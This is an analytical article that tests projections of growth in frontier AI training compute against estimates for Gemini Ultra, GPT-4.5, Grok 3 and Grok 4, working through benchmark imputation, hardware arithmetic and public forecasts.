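The other three estimates are imputed from benchmarks, a method with an average error of 2.2x, but some outside evidence is available for two of them. In its breakdown of OpenAI's 2024 spending on compute, Epoch AI gave GPT-4o a range of 1e25 to 5e25 FLOP (10th to 90th percentile), so the estimate of 3.8e25 is towards the high end. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's" to train. Epoch converted a similar remark about its successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, into a range of 1.1e25 to 1.0e26 FLOP. A cost figure this vague does little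 more than rule out a very large training run.

None of the five central estimates exceeds the 5e25 FLOP for Gemini Ultra. Nor do the available estimates for other 2024 models on the list, including Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus (1.6e25) and GLM-4-Plus from the Chinese company Zhipu (3.6e25). The projection band for December 2024 ran from 1.6e26 to 4.4e26 FLOP, or 3 to 9 times Gemini Ultra's record.

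Epoch couldn't estimate the training compute of OpenAI's reasoning model o1 from its test scores, and it had no figure for the video generators Sora and Veo 2. But its spending breakdown assumed that training o1 and its relatives added between 1% and 30% to the compute of the underlying models, presumably GPT-4o and its smaller version. If GPT-4o took 5e25 FLOP, o1 would have taken at most 6.5e25. For Sora Turbo, which OpenAI released in December 2024, the top of the range was 1e26, so neither model reaches the band. Veo 2 is harder to rule out because Epoch gave it no upper limit, but Epoch later named Grok 3, from February 2025, as the first model in its dataset above 1e26 FLOP.

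Which model used the most training compute is less certain than the gap between the largest model and the band. If Gemini Ultra took 3e25 FLOP, which is well within its estimate's error range, then Llama 3.1 405B set a new record in July 2024. The record would then have been 3.8e25 FLOP instead of 5e25, still less than a quarter of the band's lower end.

An underestimate would matter more. If Epoch's figure for Gemini Ultra is 3.2 times too low, the true figure is about 1.6e26, which would put the record on the 4x line in December 2024. Gemini Ultra's compute would then have been nearly twice the top of the band when it came out, but the record would still not have grown in 2024. The lack of growth that year is therefore much more certain than the record's distance from the line.

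In 2023 SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, predicted that Google would exceed GPT-4's pre-training compute by 5x before the end of the year, and saw a clear path to 20x by the end of 2024. On Epoch's estimate for GPT-4, those multiples are about 1e26 and 4.2e26 FLOP, close to the top of the band. Gemini Ultra used only about 2.4 times as much compute as GPT-4, and Google released nothing known to be larger in 2024. But SemiAnalysis had based the 20x figure on the hardware Google was installing and left open whether Google would release such models. The lack of a larger public model is therefore weak evidence that Google couldn't have trained one.

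### Why the record moves in steps

The record for training compute rises only when someone releases a larger model. If compute grows 4x a year on average and a new record comes every 18 months, each record must be 4^1.5, or 8, times as large as the one before. Just before each release, the old record is therefore one-eighth of the value on the trend line through the records, even though growth is exactly on trend.

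There was a similar pause before GPT-4. Google's PaLM, released in April 2022, was trained with 2.5e24 FLOP, and models built on it had raised the record only to about 2.7e24 by the time OpenAI released GPT-4 eleven months later.

| Date | Record at that point (FLOP) | Projection band (FLOP) | How far below the band |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023, just before GPT-4 | 2.7e24 | 1.4e25 to 2.7e25 | 5 to 10 times |
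| December 2023, just before Gemini Ultra | 2.2e25 | 4.0e25 to 8.8e25 | 2 to 4 times |
| December 2024 | 5.0e25 | 1.6e26 to 4.4e26 | 3 to 9 times |

The gap at the end of 2024 was therefore slightly smaller than the one GPT-4 had closed. The projection would have looked like a clear failure in early March 2023 and a success two weeks later.

Hardware is one reason compute grows in steps. Even a training run at the bottom of the band in December 2024 would have required about 47,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 100 days (at 40% utilisation and a peak of about 9.9e14 FLOP per second per chip). Meta had trained Llama 3.1 405B on about 16,000 of them. A company has to finish a new cluster to make up that difference, because running the old one slightly longer isn't enough, and then it has to train, test and release a model.

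Companies also plan in generations. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has historically raised training compute by around 100x with each whole-numbered GPT model, which would take 3.3 years at 4x a year and 2.9 years at 5x. If only one company trained models at this scale, the record for training compute could easily stay flat for three years. It usually rises sooner because several companies are on different schedules, but a year can still pass without a larger model.

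Sevilla offered Filan two guesses about why growth is nevertheless fairly smooth over longer periods. Citing an interview with Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, he suggested that developers increase scale gradually to avoid wasting an enormous run on methods that fail at that size. He also pointed out that developers who wait will get more out of the same money, because training techniques and, to a lesser extent, chips will improve. Both factors limit how far a new record can exceed the last one. The second also gives a company that already has a competitive model a reason to delay its next very large run.

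A line fitted to the top ten models is less prone to this problem, because a model can count towards the fit without setting a record. Cottier and colleagues selected models this way and got 45 between October 2015 and the end of 2023, or five to six a year, which is much more often than records are set.

The record for training compute stayed the same in 2024, but compute grew a lot among the models ranked below it. Epoch AI lists only four models at 1e25 FLOP or more at the end of 2023 (GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, Inflection-2 and Gemini Ultra), so the tenth-largest model was below 1e25. A year later the tenth-largest was at about 2.1e25, more than twice as much, and GPT-4 had fallen from third place to joint ninth. A regression on these models correctly keeps rising through 2024, because the typical very large model did get larger.

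However, the top ten could not keep growing for long without a new record. At the end of 2024, the largest model in the top ten, Gemini Ultra, had used only 2.4 times as much training compute as the smallest. If the compute of the tenth-largest model had kept growing 4x a year, it would have matched Gemini Ultra's in under eight months, around August 2025.

### Reading the evidence in December 2024

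The growth rate of the training compute record depended on the dates chosen. From GPT-3 to Gemini Ultra's release, it was 4.3x a year. Extending the period to December 2024, when Gemini Ultra still held the record, lowers the rate to 3.1x. From GPT-4's release to December 2024, it was only about 1.6x. The two lower figures are biased downwards because they end after a long period without a new record, while the 4.3x is biased upwards because it ends just as a new record was set. A careful reader would have treated 3.1x and 4.3x as rough limits until the next large model appeared.

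Rahman and colleagues had expected the top models to pass 1e26 FLOP in 2024. On 22 October 2024, Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* (2024) still listed no model above that mark, and projected that at 4x yearly growth models would pass it in "2024 or 2025". Grok 3 passed it in February 2025, so the earlier forecast missed, but not by much.

The miss looked much smaller against Epoch's extrapolation to 2030, which started from the August 2024 record and gives only 7.9e25 FLOP for December. The actual record was lower by a factor of 1.6, which is within the error of almost any of these estimates. But restarting the projection from the current record leaves out the months in which the record didn't grow, so a forecaster who does this every year can never be far off.

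Companies may also have trained larger models that they hadn't yet released. If internal models were two to four times as large as public ones, as Sevilla had suggested to Filan, the largest had used 1e26 to 2e26 FLOP, around the bottom of the band. OpenAI probably trained GPT-4.5 between May and September 2024, but didn't release it until February 2025. In December 2024, an outsider could suspect that such runs existed but had no good way to estimate their compute.

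It would have been equally wrong to conclude from this evidence that compute growth had stopped or that the 4-5x rate was confirmed, because the group of largest models was still growing but the record was not. The gap before GPT-4 gives a rough date by which a flat record would have become more worrying. If the record had stayed at 5e25 FLOP, its distance from the 5x line would have matched the March 2023 level in early January 2025, and its distance from the 4x line would have done so in late April. Grok 3 came out between those two dates.

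## GPT-4.5, a run with two conflicting estimates

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025, ten days after xAI released Grok 3. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) describes it as the company's "largest and best model for chat yet" and as "very large and compute-intensive". The announcement gives test scores but not the number of parameters, chips or FLOP. Epoch AI has published one estimate of the training compute in FLOP and another set in chips and days, and the two differ by a factor of about four.

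OpenAI's staff did give a rough multiple. *OpenAI Chief Research Officer Mark Chen* (Kantrowitz, 2025) quotes Chen as saying on release day that the model "lies at that next order of magnitude". *GPT 4.5*, a page of technical notes, excerpts a video in which OpenAI staff discuss the training run. Amin Tootoonchian, the company's chief system architect, said the team was "aiming for another 10x jump" and that no single cluster had enough compute for it. On a logarithmic scale, 10x is half of OpenAI's usual 100x step between whole-numbered GPT models.

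Ten times Epoch's estimate for GPT-4 would be 2.1e26 FLOP. However, Chen counted efficiency improvements as well as compute towards an order of magnitude. If better methods supplied a factor of 3.3, extra compute had to supply only a factor of three, which gives 6.3e25 FLOP. Tootoonchian's remark was about compute, which favours the higher estimate, but it described OpenAI's goal and not necessarily what it achieved.

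### Epoch AI's two estimates

In its mid-2025 list of models above 1e25 FLOP, Epoch AI estimates GPT-4.5's training compute at 6.4e25 FLOP, a figure imputed from benchmark scores and labeled Low-precision. The estimate is only slightly above the one for Gemini 1.0 Ultra (5.0e25) and 1.7 times the one for GPT-4o. When Epoch tested the method, errors ranged up to a factor of five, so the true value could be anywhere from 1.3e25 to 3.2e26 FLOP.

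The same list is slightly inconsistent about GPT-4.5. Epoch groups GPT-4.5 with Grok 3 as "next-generation" models of possibly comparable scale when explaining its guess for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, but its estimate for Grok 3 is more than five times its estimate for GPT-4.5.

For its breakdown of OpenAI's 2024 spending, Epoch AI set the imputed figure aside. It estimated the cost of GPT-4.5 directly from the hardware, because it had more evidence about the cluster and the length of the run than about the FLOP. These were its assumptions:

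| | 10th percentile | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 chips | 40,000 | 100,000 |
| Days of training | 90 | 165 |
| Price per chip-hour | $1.50 | $3 |

The number of chips comes from satellite images of Microsoft's data centre site in Goodyear, Arizona, and from a third party's estimate. Epoch thought training probably began in May 2024 and ended in September.

Epoch didn't convert these assumptions into FLOP, but the hardware formula makes that easy:

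1. An H100 peaks at about 9.9e14 16-bit operations per second. At 40% utilisation, it performs about 4.0e14.
2. A day has 86,400 seconds, so one chip performs about 3.4e19 FLOP a day.
3. At the low end, 40,000 chips for 90 days is 3.6 million chip-days, or 1.2e26 FLOP.
4. At the high end, 100,000 chips for 165 days is 16.5 million chip-days, or 5.6e26 FLOP.

The geometric mean of the two extremes is 2.6e26 FLOP. The extremes are wider than an 80% interval, because the cluster size and the duration are less likely to both be at the low end than either is alone. If the two errors are independent and roughly log-normal, the 80% interval is about 1.5e26 to 4.6e26 FLOP. Utilisation matters less than cluster size. At 30% utilisation, the low extreme falls to 9.2e25 FLOP, and at 50% the high extreme rises to 7.0e26 FLOP.

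The cost range is even wider, from $130 million to $1.2 billion depending on the combination of assumptions, with a middle value of about $390 million. At $2 per chip-hour, a 6.4e25 FLOP run would have cost only about $90 million.

Epoch's later statements also fit the hardware estimate better. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) says GPT-4.5 cost slightly less than Grok 4, which cost roughly $500 million. An illustration in the main text uses $200 million for pre-training, which would buy about 1.4e26 FLOP at the same $2 rate. Epoch also thought GPT-4.5 had "very likely" used more compute than GPT-5, but it didn't publish a new FLOP figure in that article. Any later revision of the database entry has presumably stayed below Grok 4's figure, since Epoch still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run in September 2026.

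### Why the test scores might understate the compute

Benchmark imputation usually makes newer models look larger than they are. That bias would put the true figure below 6.4e25 and widen the gap, but it is probably small here because OpenAI seems to have trained GPT-4.5 in the same summer that Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, one of the models behind Epoch's curves.

The imputed figure could also be too low because the extra compute went into abilities that many benchmarks barely measure. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, warned that the model "won't crush benchmarks" (Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI launches long-awaited GPT-4.5*). Its gains over GPT-4o were very uneven. OpenAI reported 62.5% against 38.2% on SimpleQA, which tests recall of facts, and 71.4% against 53.6% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. On a multilingual knowledge test, it reported only 85.1% against 81.5%. Epoch takes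 the median across benchmarks, so the imputed figure depends a lot on which ones are included.

The S-shaped curves also become less informative near the top. Suppose that on one benchmark, ten times as much compute raises a score from 50% to 73%. On that curve, going from 50% to 52% takes 1.2 times as much compute, while going from 93% to 95% takes 2.3 times as much. A small loss of marks there for an unrelated reason, such as errors in the test questions, can therefore hide a large increase in compute.

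Data may have been a problem too. In the video excerpts, OpenAI's staff said that with GPT-4.5 they had become "much more data bound" in some respects. If OpenAI had to repeat data or use worse data, each extra FLOP would have improved the model less than Epoch's curves imply. The curves come from models trained with at most 3.8e25 FLOP, whose developers were less likely to have this problem.

### Why the hardware estimate might be too high

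Multiplying chips by days gives the compute used by everything that ran on the cluster, but training compute includes only the final run. OpenAI's staff mentioned "very large de-risking runs", which are trial runs to find problems in advance. If some of these took place between May and September, the hardware estimate wrongly includes them. Chen also told Kantrowitz that OpenAI often stops a run, analyses it and restarts it, and that it had done this with GPT-4 and other models as well. A restart wastes little compute if it uses a recent saved copy, but could waste weeks of training if it goes much further back.

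Utilisation may have been below 40%. At one point the projected finishing date was about two years away, but it moved closer as engineers fixed problems during the run. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that training across several clusters is also less efficient than training in one. Satellite images can show a site's size, but not how many of its chips were used for a particular model.

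These problems would have to be severe to close the gap. If OpenAI lost a third of the time in the middle scenario and averaged 30% utilisation for the rest, the total would still be 1.3e26 FLOP, twice the imputed 6.4e25. With the middle values for chips and days, average utilisation would have to be about 10% to match the imputed figure. Even with the smallest cluster and the shortest run, it would have to be 21%.

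There are also reasons the hardware estimate might be too low. Training across several clusters could mean that OpenAI had more chips than those at Goodyear. Using 8-bit arithmetic for most of the training could also have up to doubled the FLOP count. With that doubling, 100,000 chips running for 165 days would give 1.1e27 FLOP, but this figure assumes a favourable value for every input.

The hardware estimate probably deserves more weight, because Epoch had direct evidence for its inputs and the imputation's margin of error is wide enough to include most of the hardware range. Epoch's estimation guide recommends combining benchmark evidence with what is known about a developer's computing resources, as Epoch did for Gemini Ultra.

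### Estimates by other analysts

A commenter on the forum post *How To Update if Pre-Training is Dead* estimated 3e26 FLOP, assuming 100,000 H100s, a rounded peak of 1e15 operations per second, 40% utilisation and three months of training. The cluster size is at the top of Epoch's range for it, and the training time is at the bottom of its range. The estimate doubles to 6e26 if the run used 8-bit arithmetic, which the commenter thought OpenAI had hinted at in its release video.

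The same commenter calculated that the most efficient model for 5e26 FLOP would have about 830 billion active parameters and 120 training tokens per parameter. That is about 100 trillion tokens, more than six times what Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. OpenAI could have reached that total by repeating its data several times, but the remark about being data bound makes it harder to believe.

Interconnects' *GPT-4.5*, a newsletter article, estimates that the model used about ten times GPT-4's compute, with five times the parameters and twice the data. The article says these numbers don't come from OpenAI. It suggests 5 to 7 trillion parameters in total, of which about 600 billion might be active. A model with that many active parameters would have trained on 58 trillion tokens at 2.1e26 FLOP, or 18 trillion at Epoch's estimate of 6.4e25. Llama 3.1 405B trained on 15.6 trillion, so the lower compute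 estimate implies a more ordinary dataset, if the guess about active parameters is right.

Outside experts cited by Kahn guessed that the model was smaller, with 4 to 5 trillion parameters, compared with perhaps 1.8 trillion for GPT-4. If the same share of parameters was active in both models and the training data doubled, GPT-4.5 would have used 4.4 to 5.6 times as much compute as GPT-4, or about 9e25 to 1.2e26 FLOP. This is between Epoch's imputed figure and the middle of the hardware range.

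Comparing GPT-4.5's cluster with GPT-4's avoids guessing the utilisation, provided it was similar in both runs. Josh You, an Epoch analyst, told Transformer that an H100 is about three times as good as an A100. That makes 40,000 to 100,000 H100s equivalent to 120,000 to 300,000 A100s, or 5 to 12 times the 25,000 that OpenAI reportedly used for GPT-4. Allowing for the length of each run, GPT-4.5 would have used 4.5 to 21 times as much compute as GPT-4. The geometric mean of that range is just under 10, which gives about 2e26 FLOP and is in line with what OpenAI's staff said they were aiming for.

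The agreement among the higher estimates is weak evidence because most of them depend on the same reports about clusters. Any error in Epoch's figure for GPT-4 also carries over to the estimates that start from it. An analyst who doubted the reports about Goodyear would have much less reason to prefer 2e26 to 1e26.

### Release date or end of training

Growth of 4x to 5x a year from GPT-3 gives 2.2e26 to 6.3e26 FLOP by the end of February 2025. If OpenAI finished training GPT-4.5 in mid-September 2024, the relevant range is 1.2e26 to 3.0e26 FLOP. The table compares the two estimates for GPT-4.5 with both ranges.

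| Estimate (FLOP) | Against the band at release | Against the band at end of training | Yearly growth since GPT-3, by release / end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.4e25 (imputation) | 3.4 times below | 1.8 times below | 3.1x / 3.5x |
| 1.2e26 (hardware, low) | 1.8 times below | at the bottom | 3.5x / 4.0x |
| 2.6e26 (hardware, middle) | inside, near the bottom | inside, near the top | 4.2x / 4.8x |
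| 5.6e26 (hardware, high) | inside, near the top | 1.9 times above | 4.9x / 5.8x |

Changing the date shifts the projected band by a factor of about two, while switching between the imputed figure and the middle of the hardware range changes the estimate of GPT-4.5's compute by a factor of four. OpenAI appears well behind the projection if one uses the imputed figure and the release date, but on track with the middle hardware figure, whichever date is used.

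The end of training is closer to the time when OpenAI had the chips, and the five months between then and release may have had more to do with testing, serving costs or product plans. But the end date is inferred, while the release date is public. The growth rates in the last column also mix two kinds of date, because they start from GPT-3's release. If OpenAI had finished training GPT-3 three months before releasing it, a projection from one end of training to the other would give about 1.6e26 to 4.5e26 FLOP for September 2024. The middle hardware estimate would still fall within that range, but the low one would be slightly below it.

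OpenAI's own multiple implies slower growth over the shorter period since GPT-4. A tenfold increase works out to about 3.2x a year between the two releases, which were just under two years apart, or 3.0x a year between the ends of the two training runs, which were about 2.1 years apart. At 4x a year, GPT-4.5 would have needed about 15 times GPT-4's compute by its release. A model with ten times GPT-4's compute can still be close to the line of 4x yearly growth from GPT-3, because GPT-4 was above that line.

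The disagreement matters much less for a line fitted to 42 models over five years. If the fitted rate is 4.8x a year, raising the last model's estimate from 6.4e25 to 2.6e26 FLOP increases the rate only to about 5.0x.

The date also affects which model counts as the first to pass 1e26 FLOP. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) credits Grok 3, which is compatible with both estimates for GPT-4.5 because Grok 3 came out first. If the hardware estimate is right, though, OpenAI had probably completed a run above 1e26 by September 2024. Rahman and colleagues forecast that the top models would pass that mark in 2024, which would then have been correct for training and off by less than two months for release.

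## Grok-3 and Grok 4, the largest known runs of 2025

xAI disclosed more about its hardware than OpenAI did, so the estimates for its two large models of 2025 depend less on leaks. They depend instead on what the company and its founder, Elon Musk, chose to announce, often in loosely worded multiples. In mid-2025 Epoch AI put Grok 3 at 4.6e26 FLOP, and its later figure for Grok 4 is about 5e26. Both are inside the projection band, though both may be somewhat too high.

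### Grok 3: a known cluster and a stated multiple

Epoch based its Grok 3 estimate on the training time, the available hardware and statements by xAI and Musk. The hardware was Colossus, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee. Fortune (2024) reported that xAI brought it online at the start of September 2024 with 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, more than any other cluster. At 40% utilisation, these chips perform about 3.4e24 FLOP a day.

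xAI released Grok 3 on 17 February 2025, 24 weeks later. Using the whole cluster for the whole period would have given about 5.7e26 FLOP. An estimate of 4.6e26 requires 134 days, which fits but leaves only about five weeks for testing, interruptions and other work. There may have been more chips towards the end, since xAI later doubled the cluster to about 200,000, according to the trade magazine R&D World.

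xAI's own statements compare Grok 3 with Grok-2. Musk announced before the release that pre-training had taken 10 times as much compute as Grok-2, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk confirms that Grok 3 is coming soon*. At the launch, xAI's researchers gave a multiple of 10 to 15, according to SiliconANGLE's *Elon Musk’s xAI unveils Grok-3 with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2025). Epoch's estimate for Grok-2 is 3.0e25 FLOP, so these multiples imply 3.0e26 to 4.5e26 for Grok 3. Epoch's 4.6e26 is slightly above the top of that range.

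An estimate stated as a multiple of Grok-2's training compute depends on the Grok-2 figure, which looks reasonable. Fortune put that model's cluster at about 15,000 chips, which would need 58 days at 40% utilisation to reach 3.0e25 FLOP.

R&D World reported a total of about 200 million GPU-hours for Grok 3, or 83 days on 100,000 chips. That is 2.8e26 FLOP at 40% utilisation and 3.6e26 at 50%. Reaching 4.6e26 would require about 65% utilisation, well above the usual range for large runs. Epoch's list of notable models, which runs to September 2025, has a lower figure of 3.5e26 for Grok 3. That figure implies 49% utilisation and is easier to reconcile with both the chip-hours and xAI's multiples.

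Epoch rates the 4.6e26 estimate High-precision and its GPT-4 estimate Low-precision, although it used chips and training time for both. The difference is presumably that xAI stated many of the inputs publicly, while the details of GPT-4 leaked. So the label mostly reflects disclosure, and doesn't mean that anyone outside xAI has verified the inputs.

The remaining uncertainty matters little for the projection, which gives a range of 2.1e26 to 6.1e26 FLOP for February 2025. The 200 million GPU-hours would reach the bottom of that range at only 30% utilisation, and the compute totals implied by xAI's multiples all fall within it.

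### Grok 4: 246 million chip-hours

Epoch AI based its estimate for Grok 4, which xAI released on 9 July 2025, largely on what it knew about Grok 3's training resources and on assumptions about how much xAI had scaled them up. It arrived at 246 million H100-hours, from which it calculated a cost of $490 million, at about $2 per chip-hour, and electricity use of 310 GWh.

Epoch calculated both the cost and the electricity use from the same 246 million chip-hours, so these figures are not separate evidence that the run was very large. If the chip-hour figure is wrong, they are wrong too. Epoch warned of "significant uncertainty" because xAI's public statements are often vague.

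The chip-hours also don't fit very well with 5e26 FLOP. At peak speed, the chips would have performed

246,000,000 × 3,600 × 9.9e14 = 8.8e26 FLOP

so 5e26 implies a utilisation of 57%. At 40%, the total would be 3.5e26 FLOP, the same as Epoch's lower figure for Grok 3. In a separate analysis of research and training costs, Epoch AI assumed only 15 to 35% for pre-training, which would give 1.3e26 to 3.1e26.

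One possible explanation is 8-bit arithmetic, which would bring the implied utilisation down to an ordinary 28%. Another is that Epoch made the two estimates with different assumptions about Grok 3. Either way, the 246 million chip-hours shouldn't count as confirmation of the 5e26 FLOP estimate.

xAI clearly had enough chips for a run of this size. The 142 days between the two releases gave a cluster of 200,000 chips about 680 million chip-hours, nearly three times Epoch's figure. Some of that capacity must have gone to experiments and to serving users. xAI could also have begun some of the work before February.

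### Counting the reinforcement learning

xAI described Grok 4 as a different kind of run from Grok 3. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. In reinforcement learning, it attempts problems and receives rewards for good answers, and the developer adjusts its parameters accordingly. According to xAI's *Grok 4* (2025), the company used its 200,000-chip cluster to run this second stage "at pretraining scale". The natural reading is that xAI spent about as much on reinforcement learning as on pre-training, but the announcement doesn't give the unit.

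Measuring compute in chip time rather than FLOP makes a large difference. The same amount of chip time probably yields fewer FLOP in reinforcement learning than in pre-training, because the model has to generate long answers before it can learn from them, and generating text leaves chips idle more of the time. Epoch AI assumes a utilisation of 5 to 20% for reinforcement learning.

Suppose that Grok 4's pre-training was as large as the whole Grok 3 run, and that xAI then spent the same again on reinforcement learning. The total depends on what "the same" means and on which Grok 3 estimate one starts from:

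| Meaning of equal spending | Grok 4, if Grok 3 took 3.5e26 | Grok 4, if Grok 3 took 4.6e26 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal chip time, with one-fifth of the utilisation | 4.2e26 | 5.5e26 |
| Equal chip time, with half the utilisation | 5.3e26 | 6.9e26 |
| Equal FLOP | 7.0e26 | 9.2e26 |

All six results fall within the July 2025 range of 3.6e26 to 1.1e27 FLOP. Epoch's estimate of 5e26 FLOP is towards the low end of the six, so it may already account for inefficient reinforcement learning.

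The result is much lower if the 246 million chip-hours cover both stages. An equal split, at 40% utilisation in pre-training and 5 to 20% in reinforcement learning, gives only 2.0e26 to 2.6e26 FLOP. Grok 3 would then still be the largest known run, ahead of Grok 4. That seems less likely, because xAI would have had to make pre-training much smaller than before or start from a smaller model.

Musk made a far larger claim at the Grok 4 launch. R&D World quotes him as saying that training had increased by an order of magnitude from Grok-2 to Grok 3 and again to Grok 4, for "100 times more training than Grok 2". A hundred times Epoch's figure for Grok-2 is 3e27 FLOP. At 40% utilisation, 200,000 H100s would need about 440 days to perform that many operations, so the claim can't be accurate for total training compute on the known cluster.

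The second factor of ten probably refers only to reinforcement learning. Palazzolo, in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, reported that xAI used 10 times as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as for Grok 3. If Grok 4's reinforcement learning used about as much compute as its pre-training, and pre-training hadn't grown since Grok 3, then reinforcement learning added only about 10% to Grok 3's pre-training compute. Whether Epoch counted it would therefore make little difference to Grok 3's total.

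Musk may also have counted better methods as extra training. xAI claimed a sixfold improvement in compute efficiency for Grok 4. Epoch's estimate of 5e26 is 17 times its figure for Grok-2, and 17 times six is about 100. This may be a coincidence, but developers combine efficiency gains with raw compute often enough that a stated multiple is hard to use without knowing what it includes.

### Forecasts of the largest run

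Epoch AI forecast in October 2024 that the top models would pass 1e26 FLOP in 2024 or 2025, and Grok 3 did so with an estimated 4.6e26 FLOP. The forecast would still be right if that estimate were four times too high.

The forecast was also easy to meet. The record in October 2024 was 5e25 FLOP, so it only had to double in a little over 14 months. That required growth of 1.8x a year from the date of the forecast, or 1.4x a year from the release of Gemini Ultra. The result is consistent with 4x yearly growth, but less than half that rate would also have produced it.

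Other public forecasts provide only a limited test. The 32 participants who answered *Will the US government deem that an AI model has been trained* (2024) on the forecasting website Metaculus gave a 90% chance that the government would recognise a run of at least 1e26 FLOP before 2026. Metaculus annulled the question on 20 January 2025, four weeks before Grok 3 came out, probably because Donald Trump took office that day and revoked the executive order containing the government's 1e26 reporting threshold. The forecast was therefore never scored, though the participants may well have been right about the compute.

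An older Metaculus series did produce results. In *What will be the maximum compute (in petaFLOPS-days) ever used in training* (2021), Metaculus asked forecasters to predict the largest run by several dates. A petaFLOPS-day is 1e15 operations per second for a day, or 8.64e19 FLOP. For one date that had passed by January 2025, Metaculus recorded a result of 321,000 petaFLOPS-days, or 2.8e25 FLOP. The median forecast of 17,000, or 1.5e24 FLOP, was too low by a factor of 19, and even the upper quartile was too low by a factor of nearly nine.

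Forecasters did better on cost than on compute. In Metaculus' *What will the most expensive AI training run be*, one year's question resolved at $178 million, against a median forecast of $128 million and an upper quartile of $214 million. Neither result is much evidence about growth after May 2024, because the compute result is below Epoch's estimate for Gemini Ultra and the cost question had resolved by October 2024, before Grok 3 existed.

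The more aggressive *AI 2027* scenario, a detailed story about rapid AI progress, had a leading company's public model at 1e27 FLOP by late 2025, twice the actual record on Epoch's figures. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, a review by the scenario's own forecasters at the AI Futures Project, judged that compute was mostly on pace, "with the possible exception of growth in the largest training run". It estimated, with extremely wide uncertainty, that no leading company had trained a model with substantially more compute than GPT-4.5. That is compatible with Epoch's figure for Grok 4 only if GPT-4.5's compute was near the upper part of the range estimated from its hardware, or if the review didn't count xAI as a leading company.

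In March 2025, 13 Epoch AI staff members forecast investment in the largest run of 2028 and the number of models near the frontier in 2027. In *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025), the RAND Forecasting Initiative asks whether anyone will train a model with at least 1e27 FLOP before June 2027. Reaching that threshold would require Grok 4's training compute to double only once in nearly two years, or grow 1.4x a year.

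By December 2025, the consensus in RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* was an 81% chance that a US developer would reach 1e27 FLOP in a training run and a 55% chance that a non-US developer would. The 55% is surprisingly high, since the largest run by a non-US developer in Epoch AI's mid-2025 list took 3.6e25 FLOP, and reaching 1e27 would require a 28-fold increase. The question resolves on developers' statements or Epoch's estimates, so a large enough run might not count if it is undisclosed.

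### Growth since GPT-3 and since Gemini Ultra

The size of the two runs tests the projection more strictly than the date on which a model passed a threshold. For Grok 4, the growth rate since GPT-3 is

(5e26 ÷ 3e23)^(1/5.12) = 4.3x a year

and since Gemini Ultra, which came out 1.59 years earlier, it is

(5e26 ÷ 5e25)^(1/1.59) = 4.3x a year.

The table gives the corresponding rates for both estimates of Grok 3, and also uses GPT-4 as a starting point.

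| Starting point | Grok 3 at 4.6e26 | Grok 3 at 3.5e26 | Grok 4 at 5e26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (May 2020) | 4.7x | 4.5x | 4.3x |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 4.9x | 4.3x | 3.9x |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra (December 2023) | 6.4x | 5.1x | 4.3x |

Gemini Ultra was the last record before the May 2024 fit, so only the final row is properly out-of-sample. The other two rows include growth that Epoch had already used to estimate the trend.

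The out-of-sample rate is also the least certain, because it covers a short period and starts from Gemini Ultra, a poorly documented run. If Gemini Ultra used five times as much compute as Epoch estimates, growth to Grok 4 was 1.5x a year, and if it used a fifth as much, growth was about 12x a year.

The rate since GPT-3 is much less sensitive to such errors. If Epoch's figure for Grok 4 is off by up to a factor of three in either direction, the rate is between 3.4x and 5.3x a year. Assuming 40% utilisation of the estimated chip-hours gives 3.5e26 FLOP for Grok 4 and a rate of almost exactly 4.0x. Growth over the five years was therefore probably around 4x a year or slightly more.

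Grok 4 came out less than five months after Grok 3. At 4x to 5x a year, the record for training compute would have grown by a factor of 1.7 to 1.9 in that time. Epoch's figures imply that it grew by a factor of only 1.1 from the higher Grok 3 estimate, or 1.4 from the lower one. The growth rate therefore falls from Grok 3 to Grok 4 in every row of the table.

### The record without xAI

Both models that put the 2025 record inside the band came from xAI and were trained on the same cluster, so they may be evidence about xAI rather than the industry. A simple check is to exclude xAI and see which run would have held the record when Grok 4 came out in July 2025.

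| Largest run | Estimate (FLOP) | Compared with the July 2025 band | Yearly growth since GPT-3 | Yearly growth since Gemini Ultra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, from test scores | 6.4e25 | 5.6 times below | 2.9x | 1.2x |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5e26 | 2.4 times below | 3.4x | 2.0x |
| GPT-4.5, middle of the hardware range | 2.6e26 | 1.4 times below | 3.8x | 2.8x |
| Grok 4, for comparison | 5e26 | inside | 4.3x | 4.3x |

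Without xAI's models, the result depends mostly on which estimate of GPT-4.5's training compute is right. If the hardware estimate is right, the record is only slightly below the band, and GPT-4.5 was inside the band when it was released in February. If the imputed estimate is right, the record hardly grew after Gemini Ultra, apart from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

Epoch AI's estimate for Claude Opus 4 is too uncertain to settle this. Epoch labels the figure Speculative and thinks the model probably took between 5e25 and 2e26 FLOP to train, a range it reached by comparing Opus 4 with Anthropic's smaller models. Its figure of 5.2e25 FLOP for Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth doesn't help much either, because it is preliminary and was made while Meta was still training the model. Epoch thinks GPT-5, released in August, used less training compute than GPT-4.5.

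The largest gap in Epoch's data is Google's training compute. Epoch has no compute figure for Gemini 2.0 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro or the video generator Veo 3, and says only that it believes each exceeded 1e25 FLOP. SemiAnalysis described Colossus as the largest fully operational single cluster, but excluded Google from the comparison because Google is so good at training across several data centres. Epoch's data could therefore be missing a Google run as large as Grok 3.

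The objection is partly unfair, because one developer always sets the record, and excluding that developer afterward will nearly always make growth look slower. Excluding OpenAI from the March 2023 comparison, for example, would have left the record at 2.7e24 FLOP, five to ten times below the band. Epoch projected the largest models from any developer, so a single company is enough for the projection to hold.

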